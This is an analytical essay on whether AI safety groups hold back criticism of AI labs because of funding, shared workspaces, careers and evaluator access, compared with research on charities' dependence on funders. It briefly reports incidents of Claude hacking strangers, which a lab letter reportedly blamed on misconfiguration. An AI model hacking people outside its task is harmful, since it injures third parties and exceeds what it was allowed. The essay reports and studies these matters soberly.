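Douglas writes, with few qualifications, that Coefficient Giving has never directly funded advocacy for a pause in AI development, and that almost all its spending on AI governance supports the inside game. One of its largest early grants, $30 million in 2017, went to OpenAI and came with a seat on the company's board. Douglas adds that the grant was possibly larger than all spending on technical AI safety at the time.

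A funder with these preferences can make a field less critical even if nobody in it holds anything back. Suppose a field has ten groups of equal size, five that publicly criticize the labs and five that work with them. If the funder supports only the second five and they double in size, the share of the field's staff working for groups friendly to the labs rises from half to two-thirds. Someone who looked only at the field's output would see it become milder and might mistake this for self-censorship.

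Self-censorship could begin when other groups notice which organizations are growing. A director might conclude from the list of past grants that a report calling for a pause would hurt the next application, and leave the recommendation out. The funder might have welcomed it, since Dustin Moskovitz has publicly worried about Anthropic's pace.

Wasil made a stronger claim, that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, was widely and in his view correctly seen as backing strategies that suited the labs. He also said he had noticed a "very tangible shift" in how people talked about the labs and Open Philanthropy when money became scarcer. Funding had tightened after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to AI safety, collapsed in 2022. Scarcer funding could plausibly have this effect, because a group with fewer funders to turn to loses more by displeasing one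 of them. The money now expected from Anthropic's employees could make groups more or less willing to criticize the labs. Thousands of separate donors would make any one of them less important, but most would own shares in the same company.

Wasil's observation is one person's impression, and he didn't describe any funder telling a grantee to be quiet. If scarcity made people more careful, groups that gained a second large funder should have become more outspoken afterward, which could be checked in their publications.

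### Shared offices

Constellation is a shared workspace in Berkeley, California. According to Douglas, Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk team has traditionally been based there, and it also houses Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and many AI lab employees. He is less certain, but he believes Constellation is now explicitly committed to influencing AI companies from within, and understands that it once revoked MIRI's access for being too much in favor of outside pressure.

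Safety researchers who work in the same building as lab employees can learn over lunch what would take weeks of emails to discover, and can argue for a policy change with someone who can make it. But they also see those employees regularly, and most people find it harder to call a company reckless when they like the people who work there.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) illustrates how unusual AI safety's closeness to the labs is. It asks readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as a single community who go to the same parties, where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. According to the post, AI safety worked like this, partly because two of the largest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because oil companies employ few people to prevent climate change, while the labs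 employ many to make AI safe. Safety researchers might therefore have good professional reasons to spend time with lab staff, but they would still face social pressure not to criticize the labs.

Shared offices don't silence everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and has criticized the company publicly ever since. But he had already risked a great deal of money to keep his freedom to speak, so he may not be typical of people who work in shared offices.

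### Mentors and jobs

The career part of Wasil's argument is the easiest to turn into a prediction. Many people who enter AI safety hope to work at a lab, for the salary, the prestige or the chance to influence how it builds its systems. Wasil thought they were right to believe that a reputation for criticizing labs would effectively rule this out. He wrote that this produced an equilibrium in which only people who have given up on working at a lab strongly criticize labs.

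Suppose, with invented figures, that a field has 100 researchers, that 60 of them want to keep open the option of a lab job, and that half of each group think a lab's safety plan is reckless. If the 30 critics who want that option stay quiet, the public hears from only 20 of the 50 critics, and the criticism looks less than half as common as it is.

The silence can then sustain itself. If all the known critics are people who don't want lab jobs, a recruiter who reads a harsh essay may assume that its author doesn't want one either, or wouldn't fit in. That makes writing such an essay riskier for the next person who does want a job. Lab staff can also dismiss the criticism more easily because it always comes from the same few people. Even without a rule against hiring critics, this continues if managers prefer colleagues who seem to believe in the company's work, as most do.

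The equilibrium can't be as strict as Wasil's wording suggests. Jan Leike, whom he praised as a critic, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within the month. His case shows that criticizing one lab need not prevent its rivals from hiring the critic, at least for a famous, senior researcher with a choice of employers. A trainee who criticized every lab for racing would have no such rival to join. Wasil gave no example of a lab turning down a critic, so the claim that it happens rests on what job seekers believe.

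Still, some of the same people and organizations recur among the critics. Besides Leike and Kokotajlo, the critics Wasil singled out in 2024 included the Center for AI Safety, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Conjecture, a startup then run by Connor Leahy. Two years later, Hendrycks, Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Leahy all signed the statement against Anthropic. We would expect this pattern if only those who had stopped needing the labs criticized them, but also if these were simply the people who disagree with the labs most.

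For trainees, the pressure can come through a single person, their mentor. Douglas's impression is that people place a "huge premium" on finding a mentor who works at a frontier lab. The mentor suggests projects, introduces the trainee to colleagues and later writes a reference. A trainee who wanted to publicly criticize the mentor's employer would have to do so while depending on the mentor for a first job. The mentor may be open to criticism, but a trainee a few weeks into a fellowship has no safe way to find out.

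Douglas has also heard "various people" worry about antagonizing Anthropic even though they feel that participants in its fellowship mostly aren't doing safety work. This is the closest either account comes to identifying a criticism that people have kept to themselves, because we know roughly what they wanted to say, which company it was about and why they hesitated. But Douglas doesn't name these people, and we don't know how many there were or whether they eventually made the criticism in public.

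A safety organization can become less critical of AI labs because its staff are cautious, even if it doesn't depend on any lab for money or models. Published research carries its authors' names, so if a group's junior employees hope to move to a lab in two years, nobody may want to be the first author of its harshest report. The director might then choose a milder project to keep the team happy.

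### "Good judgment"

Wasil also described reputational pressure within the field. Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Wasil wrote that its core circles had labeled groups that criticized labs or took their concerns to the public as "unilateralist", "not serious" and "untrustworthy". He accepted that many people had genuine doubts about these groups, but he complained that the doubts grew, or were used to attack a group, when it openly criticized labs.

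Suppose two groups each make a careless factual error, one in a report praising an AI lab and the other in a report attacking one. If people remember only the second error, the critical group will gradually get a worse reputation for work of the same quality. Each person who repeats the story is telling the truth, so nobody feels that they are punishing criticism. Other groups will still learn that an attack on a lab has to be nearly perfect before it is safe to publish. A high standard is good for readers if it applies to everyone, but if it applies only to critics, some true criticisms will never be published.

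People in the field also hire and promote each other partly for "good judgment". Wasil called this sensible in principle, but said the criterion was so subjective that it made people afraid to disagree with mainstream views. Unlike someone who fails a coding test, someone thought to lack judgment may never be told, and can only guess whether the cause was a bad argument or an unpopular conclusion. The safest course is to share the opinions of people already known for good judgment, some of whom work at labs, so the effect is closer to conformity than to deterrence.

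The same pressure affects what kind of criticism people make. Wasil thought that effective altruists welcomed detailed ratings of labs, such as a scorecard with ten categories, more warmly than challenges to the whole approach. A scorecard can embarrass a company, but it rates only how carefully the company is building advanced AI, on the assumption that it should be building it at all. A researcher who doubts that assumption could write scorecards for years and look like an active critic without ever stating their main objection. But Wasil also said it had become "genuinely less taboo" to criticize labs than a year before, and the events of November 2026 suggest that this continued.

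### First-hand accounts

Almost all the evidence that safety organizations hold back criticism is testimony about other people. Admissions are rarer because someone who said they had softened a report to stay friendly with a lab would offend the lab, disappoint their readers and cast doubt on their earlier work. They would also be doing this for a criticism they had already decided wasn't worth the trouble.

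Wasil reported that his own ability to evaluate and criticize labs "substantially improved" when he spent more time with people in London and Washington, who had fewer ties to the labs. He added that if he had lived in those cities first and then moved to the Bay Area, he might have had the same feeling in reverse. He seems to have meant that he had trouble forming criticisms while surrounded by people who would have disagreed with them. This is not quite self-censorship, because he did not say he had withheld a criticism he already held. If this is common, asking researchers in confidence what they are holding back would miss part of the effect, since they would sincerely answer that they had nothing to add.

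Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that rated the labs on safety, disputed several of Wasil's points but agreed that people often avoid criticizing labs publicly because they worry about the consequences for themselves, their organizations or people close to them. His agreement is some evidence for the claim, because he was otherwise defending parts of the field against Wasil's complaints. However, he was describing other people's behavior, and his account dates from 2024.

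METR's admission about how it handled redactions in its 2026 exercise is the most useful so far because it comes from the organization itself and describes specific choices. METR did not say it had hidden a serious safety problem. If other evaluators behave similarly, they may usually hold back criticism through many small concessions, each of which they could defend as ordinary editing.

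## The case that their silence reflects agreement or strategy

An organization can have good reasons to say little about a lab without being afraid of it. It may think the lab is doing well enough, or that a private conversation will achieve more than a public attack. It may see campaigning as someone else's job, or think that a particular criticism is wrong or badly put.

### Agreement with the lab

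Many people who follow Anthropic closely have mixed opinions of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still "insufficient to meet the moment". He credited Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thought the culture was still inadequate. In his view, people's verdicts depend on how hard they think it is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic could plausibly succeed if that mostly takes careful management and good intentions, but if it is much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim for every lab.

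Someone with this opinion would have had trouble signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which gives Anthropic no credit for anything. They could also find facts to support either half of their opinion. In October, Nathan Calvin, who investigates the conduct of AI companies, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought were at odds with its warnings about AI. The list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, such as its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these measures were costly, but thought that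 in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

Even people who reject Anthropic's strategy can see a case for the company. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead over its rivals to use for making its AI safe. But the same essay says that Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday use, that commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. An organization that gave these points more weight could sincerely decide that Anthropic was a poor target for criticism.

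An organization could rank Anthropic first among the labs and still have a serious complaint about it, if it accepts an argument by MIRI's Nate Soares. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), which he published under a pen name, responds to the defense that a company can race more safely than its competitors. Soares says he isn't sure whether that defense justifies building the technology, but he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility also has a greater one, to do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that make the race seem necessary.

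Mowshowitz had a mixed opinion and still criticized Anthropic frankly. A week before his verdict, he had called the terms of its draft bill "not good" and said he would now find the compromise unacceptable even if the terms were good. A mixed opinion therefore explains why an organization would refuse to sign a blunt statement much better than why it would say nothing at all. Dan Hendrycks said the silent groups he described agreed with the statement, so if his report is accurate, agreement with the companies can't explain their silence.

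### Private argument

The strategic explanation is that labs change more when people they trust argue with them in private. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a version of this in an online exchange with Soares. Soares wanted lab researchers to say publicly, if they believed it, that it would be better for every company to stop. Nanda thought an internal memo would do more to change opinion inside a lab, since most safety researchers have no public profile and their colleagues don't follow what they say elsewhere. He also worried that bad press would make senior managers harder to influence by leading them to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers".

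Nanda was writing about employees, who can post in a company-wide chat and learn over time which managers are open to persuasion. An outside organization has fewer opportunities, perhaps a handful of contacts and a meeting every few months. But it may still have good reason to argue in private. It can discuss confidential details that it couldn't publish, and a manager may find it easier to fix a mistake that isn't public.

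Soares objected that audiences hear cheerful optimism from lab researchers on podcasts and conclude that scientists have the danger under control. Nanda partly agreed. He said he tried to say only true things, but that anyone who took a recent interview as his full opinion might draw the wrong conclusions. He thought this was a real drawback but worth accepting. The drawback may be greater for an outside evaluator, because the public reasonably expects an independent organization to be franker than an employee.

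Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thought that influence from within achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against honest talk. They argued that most people judge what is safe to say by watching one another, so a few who speak plainly can have a large effect. They cited Washington, where the release of ChatGPT changed the conversation about AI and displaced the cautious insider approach. Someone else replied that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do, so its effect was evidence that demonstrations change minds but little evidence about the power of speaking plainly. If that is right, an evaluator may do more good by publishing a striking test result than by denouncing the company that built the model.

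Labs do respond to public criticism. Amodei answered Calvin at length and, by Mowshowitz's account, accepted that Anthropic could have handled three things on the list better, including the letter to Congress and the draft bill. But Anthropic did not change the policy that mattered most to many critics. Amodei defended its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, saying that the company needed flexibility.

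An organization weighing whether to stay quiet for strategic reasons also has to count what people outside the lab would learn from public criticism. It can correctly judge that private argument is more likely to persuade a lab and still be wrong to keep quiet. Suppose, using invented figures, that fixing a safety problem is worth 10 units, and that private argument has a 30% chance of getting it fixed while public criticism has a 20% chance. Private argument then has an expected value of 3 units, against 2 for public criticism. But if public criticism also gives lawmakers and other labs information worth 2 units, its total rises to 4, and private argument would need a better than 40% chance of success to beat it.

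It is very hard for outsiders to check whether a group criticizes a lab in private. A group that argues with a lab every week and a group that never objects can have the same public record, and both can say they are working behind the scenes. The lab could confirm that a group had pressed it hard, but it benefits from appearing to be on good terms with respected organizations. A group could publish its memos a year or two later, if its confidentiality agreements allowed. That would show what it had said, but not whether the lab had acted on it.

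Changes at the labs don't settle the question either. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) credits Anthropic with delaying its next major training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Zarkesh had left Anthropic about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better off, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it. Private persuasion may have contributed to these decisions. But Anthropic also faced intense public criticism that autumn, and its leaders may have wanted to make some of the changes anyway.

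### When the strategy is to keep access

Strategy and self-censorship overlap. A group that tells a lab its plan is reckless but says nothing publicly is censoring itself, even if that is the more effective course. To judge whether dependence on labs distorts public debate, it is more useful to ask whether the group is quiet because of how the lab might react than whether its silence is strategy or self-censorship.

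Two evaluators might each find a serious flaw in a lab's monitoring. The first keeps it private because the lab can repair it within a month, and publishing the details sooner would help people exploit it. The second thinks the public should know, but stays silent because it expects the lab would otherwise exclude it from the next round of testing, where it hopes to catch something worse. If the lab credibly guaranteed both continued access, the second would publish, but the first would still wait. The second has therefore experienced a chilling effect, even though it wants access for the public's sake and may be making the right decision.

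The distinction matters partly because different remedies would work for each evaluator. Guaranteed access would free the second to speak but make no difference to the first. The first evaluator has a reason to stay silent only until the lab repairs the flaw, whereas the second can give the same reason at every round, because there will always be another round it wants access to. Unless the second evaluator decides in advance which findings would justify losing access, it could protect that access indefinitely without ever using it to warn anyone.

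Motives are often mixed. Nanda mentioned the practical advantages of persuasion, but also that an employee who causes trouble in the media will probably lose permission to speak to it. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving the company. In hindsight, there was often nothing concrete to fear. Someone in that state could easily describe their caution as strategy and believe it. Conversely, someone who chose private argument for good reasons may later remember the choice as cowardice if the lab ignored them.

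### The evaluator's role

Evaluators have another reason to avoid campaigns, because companies, governments and critics all need to trust their results. A lab could easily dismiss bad results from an evaluator that had already called it reckless, and critics would have reason to doubt good results from one that had publicly praised the company. An evaluator that keeps to what it has measured gives each side less excuse to ignore it.

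METR's behavior is broadly consistent with this. Mowshowitz reported in October that METR had questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low, which is roughly what we would expect from an organization trying to be accurate rather than to help or hurt a company. METR's stated reason for leaving some unflattering claims out of its 2026 report is the closest an evaluator has come to stating this position, though it concerned the contents of one report and not campaigning in general.

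Neutrality can explain why evaluators stay off joint statements, but a neutral evaluator should withhold praise as well as criticism. If an evaluator refused to sign a statement attacking a lab and then applauded the lab's new safety policy, its refusal would need another explanation. Neutrality also can't justify softening a measured result, since an evaluator's role is to report results accurately.

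Dependence on AI companies can affect which role an organization chooses. A new nonprofit might decide to publish only narrow technical findings because that is where its expertise lies, or because labs don't give access to groups that comment on their strategy. Whatever the original reason, its staff may after a few years sincerely regard broader criticism as unprofessional. If every organization with inside knowledge limits itself to narrow findings, the public will hear judgments of a lab's overall conduct mainly from people who know less about it. An evaluator could reduce this harm by stating that it doesn't judge whether a company should be building advanced AI, so that people don't mistake its silence for approval.

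### Bad criticism

Sometimes people stay quiet because they think the criticism being made is poor. Zach Stein-Perlman made this point in his 2024 reply to Akash Wasil, writing that criticism "isn't obviously good by default". He wished Wasil would think of the work as evaluation, which has to be accurate and should note what labs do well as well as what they do badly. A field that rewarded people for attacking labs would get more attacks, including inaccurate ones.

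He also said that senior people in AI safety had given "overwhelmingly positive" feedback on AI Lab Watch, his ratings website, and he was quite sure that most of them supported such efforts. He was fairly confident that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of labs. The feedback is useful evidence because he was doing the kind of work that Wasil thought the field discouraged. But as he pointed out, he heard from a skewed sample, since people who disliked the site had less reason to write to him.

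Wasil thought the scorecard was welcome partly because it posed little threat to the labs, least of all to Anthropic, which had the top score and was then senior safety researchers' favorite lab. If so, Stein-Perlman's experience shows that the field tolerated mild criticism, but is little evidence of how it would have received harsher criticism.

They also disagreed about Conjecture, the startup that had pressed for stronger public action on AI. Stein-Perlman said the company had done things that frustrated him and that most complaints about its advocacy were legitimate, not merely a reaction to its stance on labs. Wasil said he had heard nothing particularly concerning and asked for details. He expected Conjecture to face closer scrutiny than other groups because it pushed for things that would hurt the labs' interests.

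Stein-Perlman treated quality as only part of the explanation. He agreed with Wasil about the labs' soft power, partly agreed about jobs, and conceded that people often hold back for fear of the consequences. He therefore accepted that fear and honest disagreement both occur, which is more believable than a claim that either explains every case.

Concern about quality is especially reasonable with joint statements, because a signatory has to endorse every claim in the text. The November statement makes at least five. If a director thought each claim had an 80% chance of being fair, and the claims were independent, the chance that all five were fair would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The claims are related, so the actual chance would be higher. Still, a director might accept that Anthropic weakened its pledges, doubt that it did so quietly, and refuse to sign because of that doubt.

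Timing can also matter. A director who agreed with every word of the text might have thought that releasing it on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing would look like an attempt to hurt the share price. Others could answer that this was when the most people would be paying attention.

These objections apply to particular criticisms. An organization that found the statement crude could have published a better one under its own name, as Mowshowitz did with his separate posts about the bill and the company. If it rejects every criticism others write and never offers its own, poor quality becomes a less convincing explanation for its silence with each rejection.

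### Where agreement comes from

An organization's agreement with a lab can be sincere and still be a product of its dependence, for instance through selection. Of twenty organizations, ten might trust a particular lab and ten might think it reckless. If eight of the trusting ones seek and get access but only two of the others do, 80% of the organizations with access will think well of the lab, even though none has changed its mind or hidden anything. A journalist who interviewed those ten in confidence might conclude that the people who know the lab best approve of it, when half of the original twenty think it is reckless.

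Hiring can also fill an organization with people who respect the labs. A director who respects them may find applicants who share that view more sensible, and so prefer to hire them. Critics may also leave for groups where they feel more at home, which makes the remaining staff more uniform. In the 2024 discussion of whether safety researchers should quit the labs, one participant called this "evaporative cooling" and feared that the labs would end up with almost nobody who was earnest about safety.

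Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company counted that community among its closest allies for most of its five years. People on both sides had often read the same arguments and worked with the same colleagues before any of them needed anything from the company. Much of safety organizations' goodwill toward Anthropic may therefore have come from shared beliefs. The public break in 2026 suggests that some people were open to revising those beliefs.

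Long association can also change what people believe. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He thinks the company selects for altruistic people, and that biases are especially hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them. Although he questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. He says employees have an incentive to think badly of Anthropic's rivals, because much of the company's case for racing depends on those rivals being less trustworthy. In his view, anyone who comes to think better of the rivals also has to feel less comfortable about their own work.

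Staff at an outside evaluator could face a milder version of this. After years of helping a lab test its models, they would probably find it painful to conclude that their work mainly helped a reckless company look careful. They also see the lab's safety team at its most conscientious, and may hear little from the people who negotiate its computing deals. So they might have the same trouble forming criticisms that Wasil seems to have had in the Bay Area.

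Zarkesh's account is limited evidence about these organizations. He was an employee with a salary and probably shares, while outside evaluators have weaker ties. In the months after he left, he also had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who have their own biases. They could have influenced his views as much as his colleagues once did. People who leave a lab may see it more clearly, but they may also want to believe they were right to leave.

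This makes the organizations' approval of a lab weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. If ten organizations had separately examined a lab's safety plan and approved it, their agreement would be strong evidence that the plan was sound. But when the ten share mentors, funders and former colleagues, and the lab chose to work with them partly because they already trusted it, their approval may be worth little more than that of two or three independent reviewers, even if they all say exactly what they think.

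## What happens to criticism when other organizations depend on those they watch

Charities that take government money have faced a similar problem for decades, and there are enough of them to study statistically. Most American studies find that these charities are at least as politically active as others. But when researchers ask charities directly, many say they hold back criticism for fear of losing funds. There is less evidence about company money, except in medicine, where research tends to favor the company that pays for it.

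### Government money and political activity

*Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) explains why government money could make a charity either less or more politically active, then tests which effect is stronger. A charity may avoid attacking an agency that funds it. Even if nobody there is afraid, grant applications and paperwork may leave little time for politics. On the other hand, a charity with a government contract has a reason to lobby for more money. And if few other organizations can run the agency's shelters or training programs, the agency can't easily drop a charity that complains.

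Some of Chicago's major African American churches stayed fairly passive during the civil rights movement because they relied on money that Mayor Richard Daley controlled. In San Francisco, by contrast, nonprofits packed legislative chambers with elderly or disabled clients to press for better funding.

The first test used interviews with leaders of 1,236 American religious congregations in 1998, about 3% of which received government money for social services. The interviewers asked about eight political activities, such as lobbying, registering voters and organizing a march. Of the congregations with government money, 59% had done at least one, compared with 41% of the others. Outgoing congregations might be more likely to seek grants and to get involved in politics, so Chaves and colleagues adjusted for how active each congregation was in its community, as well as its size, religious tradition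 and other characteristics. Government money was still positively associated with all eight activities, and four of the associations were statistically significant.

The second test followed 229 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 to 1994, when 156 remained. By interviewing the same organizations repeatedly, the researchers could check whether those with government money were more or less likely to lobby in later years.

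| Period | Lobbied, among those with government money at the start | Lobbied, among those without |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | 35% | 13% |
| 1984–1988 | 33% | 16% |
| 1988–1992 | 25% | 20% |
| 1992–1994 | 40% | 17% |

Much of this gap could reflect other differences between the two groups. Chaves and colleagues adjusted for those differences and, where they had the data, for whether an organization had lobbied before. They made twelve estimates, using three measures of government funding in each of the four periods. Three were significantly positive, and the other nine showed no clear effect. The safest reading is that government money did not stop these organizations from lobbying.

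Later American research supports the same conclusion. *Fear the Government?* (2016), a meta-analysis of 38 studies, found that charities with more government funding did slightly more advocacy. *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy* (Kim, Macindoe and Faulk, 2025) sorted 19 ways of engaging with policy into three types, one of them adversarial, and found that charities that got a larger share of their income from government did more of all three. The increase in adversarial advocacy is the strongest evidence against the idea that funded charities stay active only by avoiding confrontation.

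The European evidence is less reassuring. Organizations on the European Union's register of lobbyists tend to spend less on lobbying when governments provide more of their budget. *Advocacy on a Tightrope*, a survey of nonprofits in Flanders by Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues, found that the nonprofits used cooperative tactics more often than confrontational ones, and that public funding helped explain the pattern.

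Chaves and colleagues acknowledged that they recorded whether an organization lobbied, but not what it asked for. A charity that lobbied for a bigger grant therefore counted the same as one that accused an agency of neglect. This is important for the comparison with AI safety, because a request for more research credits would not count as criticism of a lab.

The studies also included few heavily dependent organizations. Only seven congregations got more than 10% of their income from government, and none got more than 27%. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, between 15% and 20% of the nonprofits got more than two-thirds of their income from government. The researchers looked for consistent evidence that the effect turned negative at high levels of dependence and found none, but acknowledged that they might have had too few such organizations to tell. Small and new nonprofits, which may be the easiest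 for a funder to frighten, were also the most likely to drop out of the study.

### What charities report about themselves

The best-known survey of whether charities feel able to speak out comes from Australia. For *Silencing Dissent*, Maddison, Denniss and Hamilton (2004) invited about 750 organizations that took part in public debate to complete an online questionnaire, and 290 did. Around 70% of respondents funded wholly or partly by government said the funding restricted their ability to comment on its policies. Several spoke of not biting the hand that feeds them. Another described the chilling effect of "wondering whether critical comment may ultimately affect our funding security".

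The 70% figure includes organizations that felt restricted only "rarely". The share that felt restricted often or always was 21% among fully funded groups and 10% among partly funded groups. The question also covered restrictions in the funding agreement, so some respondents may have been reporting a contractual restriction rather than self-censorship. When asked separately, between 21% and 28% of funded groups said their agreement did restrict what they could say. Many of those without such a clause commented that they still needed to be careful, and one wrote that there was "no written proscription but unwritten suggestions".

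Still, 58% of all respondents described their main messages as often critical of the federal government, up from 26% under the previous government. Maddison and colleagues did not report this separately for funded and unfunded groups, and about a quarter of the sample took no government money, so we can't tell how often the funded groups were critical.

A follow-up survey in 2017 drew 1,462 responses. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Australian Charities Forced on ‘Insidious’ Path of Silence* (2017) reported Sarah Maddison's view that open hostility from government had eased, but that charities had absorbed the old fears and now practiced "self-silencing". *Three reasons Australians should be concerned that NGOs' voices are not being heard* (Carson and Maddison, 2017) listed self-silencing first. The fears had some basis, because governments had stopped funding some of the most outspoken bodies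 that represented other charities (Human Rights Law Centre, *Defending Democracy*, 2017).

The next survey ran from November 2022 to January 2023, a few months after a change of federal government. *Voices for Change* (Maddison, 2023) described organizations as newly confident that they would not be punished for advocacy, although most government-funded refugee and immigration groups still feared for their funding. Only 401 organizations responded this time, and Maddison suggested that fewer responded because fewer were anxious. If so, anxious organizations are more likely to answer such surveys, and the 2004 and 2017 results probably overstate how common the anxiety was.

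British surveys about the 2014 Lobbying Act have the same weakness. The act regulates what charities and campaign groups spend in the run-up to elections. Civil Society's *Government actions 'constraining' and 'threatening' charity campaigning, says report* (2018) describes a survey by the Sheila McKechnie Foundation, which supports campaigners, in which 51% of respondents thought the act had affected their ability to deliver their mission. The PRCA, a trade body for public relations, reported that 32% had not changed their campaigning at all. The foundation's chief executive, Sue Tibballs, called the chilling effect "a rational response to this ambiguous and onerous legislation" in Bond's *New research reveals the extent to which the Lobbying Act is silencing charities* (2018). Popplewell's *6 ways the Lobbying Act restricts campaigning and undermines democracy* acknowledges that the government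 maintained the act did not restrict charity campaigning, but argues that this position was untenable.

Charities that wanted Parliament to change the act had a reason to emphasize the harm it did. The act also applies whether or not a charity takes public money, so the survey is better evidence for Schauer's point about vague laws than for the effects of dependence.

Canada once had such a limit, which allowed charities to spend only about 10% of their resources on "political activities". Under the Canada Revenue Agency's *Public policy dialogue and development activities by charities*, they can now do as much policy work as they like, provided it serves their charitable purposes and they don't support or oppose a party or candidate. International development charities had complained about the old limit, but they did not become noticeably more active in policy work in the years after the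 change. Most had never come close to the limit. Their leaders said they still feared the tax agency because of audits under an earlier government, but they also mentioned the cost of policy staff and a preference for quiet persuasion.

The Australian surveys suggest that charities' fear can fade quickly when a government changes, as we would expect if they were responding to a risk. The Canadian experience suggests that caution can also outlast the rule people blamed for it, which would make sense if the caution had become a habit or had other causes all along.

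Lack of money and staff is one of those other causes. In the 2004 Australian survey, nearly half of respondents said they often or always lacked the analysts or media staff to get their message heard, while 14% said restrictive funding agreements were often or always a barrier. In Independent Sector's *The Pursuit of Influence* (2024), American nonprofits also named resources and capacity as the main barriers to advocacy. A small AI safety group may likewise say nothing about a lab's 200-page safety report because nobody has had time to read it.

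### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Charities can become more active and less critical at the same time. Suppose a charity publishes ten policy statements a year, four of which criticize the government. It wins a government grant and uses it to hire a second policy officer. It now publishes fifteen statements a year, but only three are critical, because the director worries that the grant might not be renewed. A researcher who counts statements would record an increase in advocacy, and one who asks only whether the charity does any advocacy would record no change. The director, if asked, would truthfully report holding back criticism.

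Chaves and colleagues considered a version of this problem and argued that if government money made organizations lobby less intensively, some would have stopped lobbying altogether, and the data would show it. That is a reasonable argument about the amount of lobbying, but it doesn't address tone, because an organization can become steadily gentler without ever stopping.

A statistical study compares funded charities with unfunded ones, while a director who reports holding back compares what the charity published with what it would otherwise have published. A funded charity could therefore be more outspoken than unfunded ones and still say less than it would like.

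Directors can also be wrong about the restrictions they face. In a national survey of American nonprofits in 2000, which Chaves and colleagues cite, 68% of executives wrongly believed that the law barred them from lobbying if they received any government money. Despite this common belief, the survey found no relationship between the share of an organization's budget that came from government and how much it lobbied. Some executives may have lobbied while calling it something else.

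Softer criticism probably explains part of the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence, and the Flemish results support that. But it can't easily explain why Kim and colleagues found more adversarial activity among American charities that got a larger share of their money from government. Some of the gap probably comes from exaggeration, or from worried people being more likely to answer surveys about worry. Researchers could learn more by comparing what an organization wrote about a funder before and after a grant, and by using survey techniques designed for sensitive questions.

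### Money from companies

The positive findings about government money depend partly on recipients' financial motive to lobby for more of it. A housing charity that lobbies for more public spending on housing helps both its clients and itself. Criticizing a company rarely persuades it to give more, so we should expect company money to encourage criticism less, even if organizations fear losing it just as much.

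The best large study of company donations to charities is *Hall of Mirrors* by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021). US federal agencies invite public comments on the rules they propose, and both companies and nonprofits send them. *Hall of Mirrors* matched these comments with records of donations from companies' charitable foundations. Shortly after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

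Some of the similarity may arise because companies support nonprofits that already agree with them. The timing makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, since long-standing agreement would not begin after a donation. But a company might donate because it knows a nonprofit is about to take up an issue. The study can't measure how many objections nonprofits dropped, because an organization that decides not to object sends no comment.

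Motives are hard to establish in individual cases. In 2010 *The New York Times* reported that Save the Children had stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in the United States while it was discussing a possible grant with Coca-Cola. It had already received $5 million from PepsiCo. The charity denied any connection and said the campaign did not fit its work. Nobody showed that either company had asked for anything. Outsiders could not tell whether the charity had dropped the campaign for the reason it gave or to protect a grant.

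Medical research gives much firmer evidence that company money is associated with different conclusions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The usual measures of study quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference.

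Two well-run studies can still set up the question differently. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival, or measure the outcome on which it expects the drug to do best. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. So the 34% figure does not mean that a third of the researchers slanted their conclusions to please a sponsor.

Maddison and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which nearly half of the Australian social scientists who responded said they were reluctant to publish contentious results, especially results critical of the institutions that paid for their research. Some of them presumably published anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many withheld their results.

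### Which questions get asked

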